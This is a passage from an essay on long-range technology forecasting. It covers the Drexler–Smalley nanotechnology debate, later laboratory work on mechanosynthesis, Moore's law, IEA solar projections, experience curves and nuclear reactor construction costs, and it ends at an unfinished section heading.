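Even 69 days would be very fast, but that period begins only once the first replicator works. Chris Phoenix wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) that nobody could estimate with any certainty how long it would take to get from the first tiny fabricator to a full-sized factory, because engineers would have to debug and redesign it. A forecaster also has to estimate the years of work before the first fabricator, which can't be worked out from the doubling time.

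### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was a leading advocate of public funding for nanotechnology. In 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. Drexler answered with an open letter, and in December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed four letters between them, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*.

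In his first objection, Smalley argued that an assembler would need several fingers to control a reaction, because it must control the neighbouring atoms as well as the one it is placing. Fingers made of atoms, he said, would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release an atom once it had bonded to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms hold one another in place, much as an enzyme does.

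Smalley's misreading was partly understandable, since *Engines of Creation* does describe an arm working "atom by atom (or group by group)", but Drexler had the stronger argument. A Japanese team also published an experiment in 2003 in which a probe picked up single silicon atoms and put them back, so stickiness does not always prevent this kind of manipulation. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, considers the experiment one of the most important in the field.

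Smalley then took up the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, and machines that work in water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other materials of modern technology. If assemblers worked without water, Drexler needed to explain what chemistry they would use instead. Drexler answered that his factories contained no enzymes and that conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, as water and random motion do in a cell. He said that chemists already make diamond and semiconductors without water by depositing them from a vapour, and that machines would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until the right moment.

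Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. He argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reliable reactions would amount to more than "a very, very short list". Drexler had already written that if one set of conditions gave the wrong product, the designer could choose other conditions or another product. That is a sound reply for any single reaction, but a factory needs a whole set of dependable reactions, and calculations could not show convincingly how large that set was. Smalley overreached, however, when he treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as a sign that the idea could not work.

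Drexler had ended his first letter by quoting Smalley's remark that a scientist who calls something possible is probably underestimating how long it will take, while one who calls it impossible is probably wrong. If the remark is right, Smalley was probably too pessimistic about the physics and Drexler's supporters too optimistic about the date.

### The review of 2006

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. The Council's report, *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), readily accepted that the process worked for materials and simple devices. Self-assembly would not be enough for very complex products, because it cannot correct errors and the chance of an error rises with the number of parts.

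The committee found no mistake in the physics of Drexler's proposed factories, but it did not endorse his performance figures. His calculations relied on accepted science, but they described tools that nobody could build, and a calculation that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it. The committee compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rockets, which engineers later built, and to studies of space elevators, which no one has built.

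It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such factories "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments to test the models. Drexler called the review a milestone. He later told Open Philanthropy (2014) that there had been pressure first to prevent the study and then to make its conclusion negative. The review was less favorable to him than he suggested, since the committee had agreed only that the question was worth testing experimentally.

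The committee also calculated that if chipmakers kept halving their smallest features every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046. But it warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, which might remove the reason to keep shrinking features.

### Possible, but when?

A person's view of the physics does not determine their view of the date. In 2014 and 2015 Open Philanthropy interviewed Drexler, Phoenix and several researchers, including the physicists Richard Jones of the University of Sheffield and Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. Kurzweil (2003) had already offered a date in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*. The table shows views on the physics and views on the date separately.

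| | Does physics allow it? | When? |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley, 2003 | No | Never |
| National Research Council, 2006 | Only experiments can tell | Nobody can predict |
| Moriarty | For a limited range of materials | Well beyond a decade |
| Jones | Some form, plausibly; he doubted Drexler's route from soft, protein-like machines to hard ones | Well beyond a decade |
| Drexler and Phoenix | Yes | Possibly within a decade, given substantial investment and an agreed route |
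| Kurzweil, 2003 | Yes | Useful against poverty and disease by the 2020s |

Drexler usually declined to give a date. In 1986 he wrote that engineers cannot accurately predict when a technology will arrive, and pointed out that forecasts for the space shuttle had missed by years and billions of dollars. Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, from a book he co-wrote in 1991, says that whether nanotechnology takes ten, fifty or a hundred years depends on what people choose to work on. The decade he mentioned to Open Philanthropy was conditional on money and agreement that did not exist.

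### Hanson's critique

The economist Robin Hanson accepted the physics but thought Drexler was wrong about the future. In his 2013 essay on Overcoming Bias, he wrote of *Nanosystems* that "little in there is likely to be very wrong". He also accepted many of the economic consequences. He thought mature nanotechnology would probably waste less material, need fewer rare elements, shorten supply chains and shrink factories until they were not much larger than their products. Factories would cost less and switch quickly from one product to another, and making one more object would cost little more than the energy, cooling and raw materials it required.

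But we can't infer from this how fast the technology will develop. Hanson pictured a wide range of intermediate abilities between present industry and Drexler's factories. The same physics allows technology to improve at its current rate for a few more centuries before it reaches the limits, but it also allows progress to slow tenfold and continue for millennia while income per person falls to subsistence level.

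Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, people had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance to molecular nanotechnology, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that one to three centuries remained, rounding up from the 63 to 243 years that simple proportion gives. A larger problem is that nobody has defined the distance. A chemist who counts new reactions and an engineer who counts kilograms of product would get very different percentages. Hanson said he would love to hear more expert estimates.

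Hanson's main complaint was that Drexler assumed nanotechnology would arrive suddenly, and he warned that "one shouldn't confuse a clear vision with a short distance". Drexler's only support for the assumption was that a finished nanofactory would do many things quickly, but the speed of a finished machine is no evidence of how long it will take to develop. Hanson noted that modern industry builds jets that circle the globe quickly, but that this is no reason to think the first country to industrialise could have conquered everyone else.

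Much of Drexler's social analysis depends on that suddenness. He feared that the first country to develop nanofactories would gain an overwhelming military lead, and that terrorists would obtain unpredictable weapons. These dangers are easier to manage if the capabilities arrive gradually and rivals have time to respond. Drexler also hoped that abundance would leave nations with little reason to compete. Hanson thought this was wishful, because richer people go on wanting more, and those with less energy, fewer materials or worse designs would still be poor by comparison.

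A reader of the essay replied that one or two centuries sounded right if human minds did the work, but that sophisticated machine intelligence could be expected to speed it up. Drexler had likewise predicted in 1986 that machines would automate engineering design. The reply is a good objection to an estimate that assumes a steady pace. If AI multiplied the pace by ten, Hanson's one to three centuries would become 10 to 30 years. But the forecast would then depend on when such AI arrives, which is also uncertain, and on how much of the remaining work is design, since much of it is experiment.

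### Why no industry formed

In 1986 Drexler argued that competition would drive technology to the limits of physics, because advances that improve life or add to military power are "virtually unstoppable". Yet no government is known to have started a serious programme to build a nanofactory.

In 2001 the United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, with billions of dollars to spend. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's molecular manufacturing, while the industry had much more modest aims. Researchers already working on thin coatings, small particles and transistors had found that people took more interest when they called their work nanotechnology. They could not deliver assemblers, and they did not want the public to fear "grey goo", a scenario in which runaway replicators consume the Earth. Smalley complained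 that Drexler had "scared our children". According to Drexler, the initiative's founders took care to "spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing.

Open Philanthropy found that the initiative's budget for 2015 was more than $1.5 billion, and that nobody had a focused programme to develop Drexler's factories. The Foresight Institute's revenue in 2013 was $814,135. In 1996 Foresight offered $250,000 to the first team to build both a working nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device, and twenty years later nobody had claimed the money.

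Drexler blames politics for the slow progress, and the institutional constraint was real. Jones thought the main reason was that the science is hard. He estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly, which is a tenth of what the American initiative received in one year. Nobody spent the money this way, so we cannot tell from the history how much each explanation contributed. But American politics cannot fully explain the slow progress, because Europe and Asia also had large nanotechnology programmes and did not build assemblers either.

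Private firms had a different problem, because the early steps toward an assembler gave them nothing to sell. A company could spend a fortune learning to place a hundred atoms and still have no product. Zyvex, which calls itself the first molecular nanotechnology company in the United States, ended up selling useful products such as laboratory instruments and carbon-nanotube additives for sports equipment, but these did not lead to an assembler.

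Cheaper methods also met some of the demand that assemblers might have served. In 1959 Feynman expected tiny machines to direct chemical synthesis. Biochemists instead learned to make DNA to order with what Drexler calls "specific chemical tricks", so nobody needed to buy an assembler for that purpose. This is an evolutionary constraint, a kind that a later section examines, because each step towards the factory had to fund the next.

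Investors will pay for programmable manufacturing of machines larger than the molecular scale. Popa (2026), in *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch*, reports on a company that builds microscopic machines directly from code. Despite the company's name, these are micro-machines, typically thousands of times larger than the parts in Drexler's designs. But the company has a switch to show its customers, while no builder of assemblers has had a device to show.

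### The laboratory in 2026

Biochemists can now design proteins to order, which was the condition Drexler set in 1981. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, counts AI protein design among the foundations of Drexler's vision that are no longer hypothetical, though the factory remains a long-term goal. The next machine on the 1981 route would be a protein device that holds reactive molecules and places them wherever it is programmed to, but nobody has built a general one. Most buyers of designed proteins want medicines, sensors and industrial enzymes, and a protein that binds well to a virus may not make a good rigid robotic arm.

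DNA is further along as a construction material. In DNA origami, short strands pin a long strand into a chosen shape, and by 2006 designers could produce million-atom structures in a working day. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) describes uses in biosensing, drug delivery and electronics. Remaining obstacles include instability, immune reactions and the difficulty of large-scale manufacturing. DNA is also flexible, so it typically holds attached parts in place only to within a few nanometres, tens of times less precisely than the 0.1 nanometres in *Nanosystems*.

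Probe microscopes can already position atoms precisely, one at a time. In 1990 Don Eigler's team at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel at four degrees above absolute zero. The atoms only rested on the metal, but Drexler's machines must form strong chemical bonds by moving molecules into place, a process called mechanosynthesis.

Two experiments in 2026 came much closer. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope passes a sharp probe over a flat sample, and the operator seldom knows exactly how the atoms at the tip are arranged. The inverted version puts molecules of known structure on the flat surface as tools and builds the product on the end of the probe. In May a team used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon and extend them into short chains, bond by bond (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures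 on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, contrasts the method with ordinary synthesis, in which chemists mix compounds and let them react. In June, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reported experiments that added carbon atoms to bare silicon and removed silicon atoms from it.

These experiments weaken Smalley's claim that mechanical positioning cannot produce precise chemistry. They do not refute his remark about the short list of reactions that work, because that list is still short.

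Rintamaki divides the route to Drexler's factory into five steps: a mechanically positioned reaction, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. By 2024 experimenters had clearly taken only the first, though the carbon chains were a start on the second. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, also judged the field to be at an early stage, with scattered specialists and no unified discipline.

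Even if a microscope placed one atom every second without a mistake, it would need 32 years to build the billion-atom replicator that Drexler expected to copy itself in 17 minutes. AI may help operate the microscope. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that manipulates individual molecules. But AI would still have to move the probe with crystals large enough to see, which limit how fast it can pick up and place atoms. To work a million times faster, the microscope would need an arm millions of times smaller, and making one is much of what Drexler set out to do.

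## Solar power and computer chips: forecasts that were met or beaten

Space colonies, fusion power and molecular nanotechnology all fell behind their forecasts, but judging long-range forecasting also requires looking at forecasts that were met or beaten. Chipmakers kept pace with a 1965 forecast for ten years, and then with revised versions of it for decades. People have installed solar panels many times faster than projected by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

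### Moore's forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratory at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian maker of integrated circuits, which are silicon chips that each carry many transistors and other components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he forecast that the number of components on the most economical chip would double every year, from 50 or 60 to 65,000 in 1975.

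Moore's reasoning was mostly economic. Processing a piece of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so each component gets cheaper as engineers add more. But each extra component also adds another chance of a defect that ruins the chip. If each component fails with probability p, a chip with n components works with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the cost per working component is lowest when n is about 1/p. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, the best number of components is 50. To make it 65,000, engineers must reduce the failure rate to about one in 65,000. Moore saw no physical obstacle to this and thought that "only the engineering effort is needed".

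Moore had extended a line through five data points. Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he reported that the number of components had indeed roughly doubled every year. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, shows that the data fit the forecast less closely than Moore's graph suggested. The graph had no chips from 1965 to 1968, because hardly any chips on sale then came close to the line, and the point for 1975 was a type of memory chip that soon failed commercially. The forecast predicted what manufacturers could make more accurately than what their customers were buying.

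In the 1975 paper Moore also explained the roughly 65,000-fold growth in the number of components on a chip since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of 32, and designs that left less space empty for a factor of about 100. Little empty space was left, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. The slowdown came almost at once, because stray radiation corrupted the new memory chips he had been counting on. Over five years, doubling every two years multiplied the number of components by less than six, compared with 32 if annual doubling had continued.

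Moore was right about the new rate, and memory chips kept close to it until at least the mid-1990s. Mollick argues, though, that "Moore's law" is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore deserves full credit for a ten-year forecast, but the forty-year record is less impressive because people kept correcting the forecast.

### Customers and a shared timetable

In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore wrote that his law "is really about economics". The first main customer for chips was the American military, which needed small, light, reliable electronics and would pay for chips even when they cost more than the same circuit wired from separate parts. Computer makers followed. By the 1980s the most important product was computer memory. Manufacturers released a memory chip with four times the capacity every two or three years, many customers upgraded each time, and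 demand usually exceeded supply. Each generation of chips therefore earned money to develop the next, whereas a half-built space colony could not have earned the money to finish it.

Competition also pushed manufacturers to keep up. A company that fell a generation behind had higher costs and slower products, which Moore called "competitively catastrophic".

Even people in the industry underestimated the demand. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments forecast that in about ten years manufacturers would produce 750 million logic gates a year, which Moore thought perceptive. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse forecast 250,000 gates on one wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips, and Moore thought this ridiculous. Lester Hogan of Motorola expected a finished wafer to cost $10. If all three had been right, the whole industry would have needed 3,000 wafers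 a year, costing $30,000 in total. Knowles and Hogan were roughly right about the technology, but Haggerty's estimate of the market was far too low.

No chipmaker could keep up the pace alone, because finer lines require new lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments from other companies. In 1987 American manufacturers founded SEMATECH, a research consortium that the Defense Department helped to pay for. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how about 200 people from industry, universities and government met in 1992 to agree on a "roadmap" for the next 15 years. The roadmap set targets for line width, memory capacity and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. When the planners updated it in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could last another 15 years, but they could not agree on how it would slow down, so the planners assumed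 it would continue.

The industry beat some of these targets and missed others. The 1992 roadmap set a target of lines 0.10 micrometres wide for 2007, and Intel was making chips with 0.09-micrometre technology by 2004. The target for memory chips in 2007 was 16 gigabits, but manufacturers were selling chips of one or two gigabits that year.

By then the industry was partly using the forecast as a plan. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) argues that Moore and his associates promoted the law and established the roadmaps because Intel could keep pace only if its suppliers did. Outsiders who predicted that the trend would continue could therefore rely on the industry's organised effort to continue it. Forecasters of fusion and nanotechnology had much less to rely on, because nobody had organised those fields in this way.

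Keeping up the pace also became more expensive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Hutcheson, who had championed Moore's law for over forty years, gave up on it in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) because the cost of a given area of wafer was rising faster than the number of transistors that fit on it. Engineers could still make transistors smaller, but this no longer made them cheaper.

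### Solar projections that were too low

The IEA publishes long-range projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook* and shorter-range ones in other reports. The table compares several of these projections with the solar capacity actually installed. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, although solar panels reach their rated output only in strong sunlight.

| Projection | Solar capacity added | Outcome |
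|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | About 50 gigawatts a year | About 75 in 2016 and 100 in 2017 |
| 2018, central scenario | Falling to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | 605 in 2025 |
| October 2025 | Nearly 600 gigawatts in 2025 | 605 |
| Late 2025, current policies | An average of 540 gigawatts a year to 2035 | Not yet known |
| November 2026 | 3,600 gigawatts from 2026 to 2031, or about 600 a year | Not yet known |

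The first two rows come from ScienceAlert and from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how such errors arose. Each year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay roughly level.

The IEA can argue that its central scenario was not a forecast, since it assumed only the policies that governments had already adopted or announced. As with O'Neill's dates, this is little help to a reader who wants to know what will happen. The argument also doesn't apply to the more ambitious scenarios. pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) reports on a review of the Outlooks since 1993, which found that even the most progressive scenario had vastly underestimated solar power. PV Tech's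 *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* points out that private analysts were usually too cautious as well.

Extending the growth trend would also have produced a wrong forecast, but by a smaller factor. People installed about 1.4 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2005 and 50 in 2015, a 36-fold increase. Another 36-fold increase would have meant 1,800 gigawatts in 2025, three times the real figure. The flat forecast of 50 gigawatts was too low by a factor of twelve.

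Forecasts of solar costs were too high. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast these costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year and no projection reached 6 per cent, but costs actually fell by about 15 per cent a year.

The world had about 2,800 gigawatts of solar capacity by the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026). pv magazine USA's *Solar PV led world energy demand growth in 2025* (2026) reports that China installed nearly 61 per cent of that year's new panels. IEA PVPS (2026), a research programme on solar power, estimates that panels can now meet 10.6 per cent of the world's electricity demand, so solar power has reached common use.

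The IEA's newest forecast, which Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, again shows annual solar additions staying level, and this time it may be right. The agency had already lowered its outlook in 2025, partly because of a slowdown in China, and Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* reports a fall in total renewable capacity additions this year.

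### The experience curve

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that aeroplanes became cheaper in a regular way as factories made more of them. The relationship, now called the experience curve or Wright's law, is

C = a × x⁻ᵇ

where C is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative output (the number of units ever made), a is the cost of the first unit, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate (the experience rate already used for fusion plants) is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. A learning rate of 20 per cent, which the NASA colony study assumed for labour on its power satellites, corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative output has grown 1,024-fold and the cost is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent of what it was.

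A forecaster can also ignore output and assume the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, which economists call a generalised Moore's law. When output grows at a steady rate, the two methods give the same answer. For example, if cumulative output grows by 35 per cent a year and the learning rate is 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 9 per cent a year.

If annual installations stop growing, a learning rate implies a much slower fall in price than a trend over time does. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, the price of solar panels halves after 3.1 more doublings of cumulative installations, when the world has installed about 24,000 gigawatts. At the 600 gigawatts a year that the IEA now expects, that would take about 35 years. If the price instead kept falling by 10 per cent a year, it would halve in about seven.

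### How well do the curves predict?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such formulas on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to data from before a past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and the generalised Moore's law was a close second. Their similar performance is to be expected, since cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than a time trend.

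Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead from only six years of data. The average squared error, measured on the logarithm of cost, grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that grows with every year. With m equal to 5, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error is about three times as large. The forecasts showed no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than they had predicted.

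Solar panel prices since 2013 test the two researchers' method against data they could not have fitted it to. Panels cost $256 per watt in 1956 and 82 cents in 2013. From the 2013 price, the method gives a central forecast of about 25 cents for 2025, with a 95 per cent range from about 5 cents to $1.27. Chinese factories were selling standard panels for around 10 cents in 2025, or 7 cents in 2013 money. The price fell much faster than the central forecast but stayed inside the range, which is so wide that an investor could have made or lost a great deal of money at prices within it.

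There is less evidence on whether experts do better. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with surveys in which experts gave probabilities for future costs. In one survey, the experts' ranges looked too narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's, though the survey covered the cost of electricity rather than panels. In another, the experts' odds that panels would cost less than 30 cents a watt by 2030 were broadly similar to Farmer and Lafond's. Buyers were already paying less than that by 2019, so both forecasts were too cautious. Trend forecasts beat expert forecasts in Mullins's study, but mostly on other subjects.

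All these tests share a more serious limitation. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of data on price and output for each technology, so their sample could not include a product that failed after three years. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that were not clearly getting cheaper, among them nuclear electricity. The results show that technologies already on sale and improving tend to keep improving, but not whether a new technology will reach that point. Nobody can draw an experience curve for fusion power or assemblers, because their cumulative output is zero.

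Even for a product on sale, a forecaster using the curve must first predict how many units people will buy. Way and colleagues tested their method on more than 50 technologies, but their forecasts for solar, wind and batteries still depend on how much of each the world builds. They compared three scenarios and found that a fast move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars, mainly because building more of these technologies makes them cheaper.

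### Why panels learn faster than power stations

A solar farm rated at one gigawatt contains about two million panels, while a nuclear power station of the same rating may contain a single reactor. The world has installed roughly seven billion panels, or about 33 doublings from the first one, and has built some 650 power reactors, or about nine doublings. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, cost would fall to 13 per cent of its original level after nine doublings and to less than 0.1 per cent after 33.

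Small standard products also tend to have higher learning rates. An engineer in a panel factory can change one production step, see the result within days and throw away a bad batch. The builder of a large power station may wait ten years for the result, and must then apply the lesson at a different site, often with a new workforce and different rules. Mistakes there also cost far more, so designers have good reason to avoid experiments. In the United States, reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them.

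Rooftop solar power shows the difference within one technology, because identical panels have to be installed on different roofs. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home systems would cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. In the United States it actually cost about 13 cents before subsidies. The panels had become cheap, but much of the bill was for sales staff, permits, inspections and a day or two of work on the roof. Australians pay less than half as much per watt for a home system, partly because the permit process, an institutional constraint that cheaper panels can't remove, is easier there.

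### Who bought the early doublings?

An experience curve does not by itself show that making more of a product lowers its cost. The product may have become cheaper for some other reason, such as a discovery in a university laboratory, and people may have bought more of it as a result. If that explained the whole pattern, government subsidies for solar panels would increase the number made but cause no lasting fall in their cost.

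Germany's experience suggests that buying panels did help. Early panels had sold only where other power was even more expensive, such as on satellites and remote telephone relays. In 2000 the German parliament guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years, many times the market price, and required grid companies to buy the power. Electricity customers paid for this through a surcharge. By 2010 Germany had over 40 per cent of the world's solar capacity.

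The law created demand before solar panels could compete on price, so low prices can't have caused that demand. Panel prices rose at first because manufacturers ran short of purified silicon. Then new factories opened, mostly in China, and prices fell by about 80 per cent between 2008 and 2013. Chinese state banks had lent heavily to those factories, and laboratories had kept improving the cells, so one can't say how much of the fall was due to German demand. But companies would hardly have built so many factories without that demand.

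Public institutions therefore supported both chips and solar panels through the years when few private customers would pay for them, and they could do so in small steps. The German government could start with a few thousand roofs, watch the price, and reduce the guaranteed payment for new owners, which it did repeatedly. O'Neill's sponsors, by contrast, would have had to commit tens of billions of dollars before the first power satellite sold any electricity.

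## Nuclear fission and supersonic airliners: working technologies that stayed small

Governments also paid for the early years of nuclear fission and supersonic air travel, and both technologies worked. The Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania, the first full-scale nuclear plant in the United States, reached full power in 1957, and Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. But both technologies were used far less than forecasters had expected. Since the physics was never in doubt, the reasons must be economic or institutional.

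### Forecasts for the year 2000

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Some of his defenders think he meant fusion. According to Wellock's *Too Cheap to Meter*, Strauss meant fission but was speaking only for himself. He had told the same audience that "a serious governmental body ought not to indulge in predictions".

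In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast at least 825 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published a world forecast in 1975, in Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*.

| Forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 | Gigawatts expected | Gigawatts in 2000 |
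|---|---|---|
| United States, AEC, 1972 | 825 to 1,500 | 98 |
| United States, AEC, December 1974 | 850 to 1,400 | 98 |
| United States, government expectations in early 1979 | 340 | 98 |
| World, IAEA, 1975 | 3,600 | About 350 |
| Centrally planned economies except China (part of the world figure) | 640 | About 45 |

Shorter-range forecasts were also unreliable. Goodman and Krymm list successive forecasts of American nuclear capacity in 1980. The forecast was 40 gigawatts in 1962, 151 in 1971 and 102 in 1974. Actual capacity was about 52 gigawatts, so the oldest forecast was the closest.

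Part of the optimism came from misleading prices. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the sales persuaded electricity companies that nuclear power was ready. Electricity companies ordered an average of 23 reactors a year from 1965 to 1973. Plant costs had already risen 15 to 20 per cent in a single year, according to an AEC report of March 1968 quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*.

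The world had 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity at the end of 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026). Reactors supplied 9 per cent of the world's electricity that year, down from about 17 per cent in the mid-1990s.

### What reactors cost in seven countries

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published the broadest set of cost data. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises their results for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all reactors built. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American costs rose sharply, but costs in most other countries rose much less, and in South Korea they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

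Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites construction costs in 2010 dollars. American plants cost about $1,000 a kilowatt in the 1960s, and the most expensive of those finished after 1979 cost nearly $11,000. South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 a kilowatt. Those begun in 1997 cost $1,690, and the latest in the data cost $1,762 to $2,061. The Korean state company chose one standard design and built it repeatedly. France also built in series, through a single national company, and typically finished its 900-megawatt reactors in 65 to 90 months with only modest increases in cost.

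Critics objected to both the measure and the data. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argue that no company can build a reactor without paying for capital, so leaving out interest hides the cost of slow construction. They calculate that the French figures omit €33 billion of a true total of €106 billion. The Korean figures came from the company that owns the reactors, and no independent auditor had checked them. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, add that the original article gives the number of Korean reactors variously as 24, 25, 26 and 28. In their own sample of 180 reactors, more than 97 per cent went over budget, and the median overrun was 65 per cent.

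The critics also complained that Lovering's team had not released its data. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, but the critics' other objections still hold. The Korean and French programmes are good evidence that a tenfold rise in cost was avoidable. The evidence that reactors get steadily cheaper with experience is much weaker, because it comes mainly from one company's account of its own costs.

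### Why American plants became more expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined 107 American plants. The cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even within each of the four most widely built designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest, so frequent design changes alone don't explain why experience failed to lower costs.

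The researchers then divided the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Pielke links this largely to changing safety rules. The government database behind the figures lists new rules, hasty reactions to them, repeated work and low morale as causes, but doesn't measure how much each contributed.

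To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30 per cent of the rise to safety procedures that interrupted construction, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and the rest to other losses of efficiency on site. In one survey, skilled workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of poor management. For example, they lacked tools or materials, or had to wait for another crew to move.

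Safety rules therefore account for between 30 and 60 per cent of the increase for this building, depending on how much of the redesign counts as a safety measure. One can't apply that range directly to the 1970s, when orders largely stopped, because four-fifths of the increase came after 1987 and the building is only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 gives a more direct measure. Part of a reactor core melted, though little radiation escaped, and regulators then imposed new requirements on plants already under construction. Pielke reports that these plants had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of plants finished earlier, and took 2.2 times as long to build. But one of them, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years and cost $3,100 a kilowatt, so builders still had some control over cost and construction time under the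 new rules.

More recently, the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about four times as much per kilowatt as the latest Korean reactors. According to a Department of Energy report that Pielke cites, the causes were components that failed tests, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce. The second reactor was cheaper than the first.

### How much was weaker demand?

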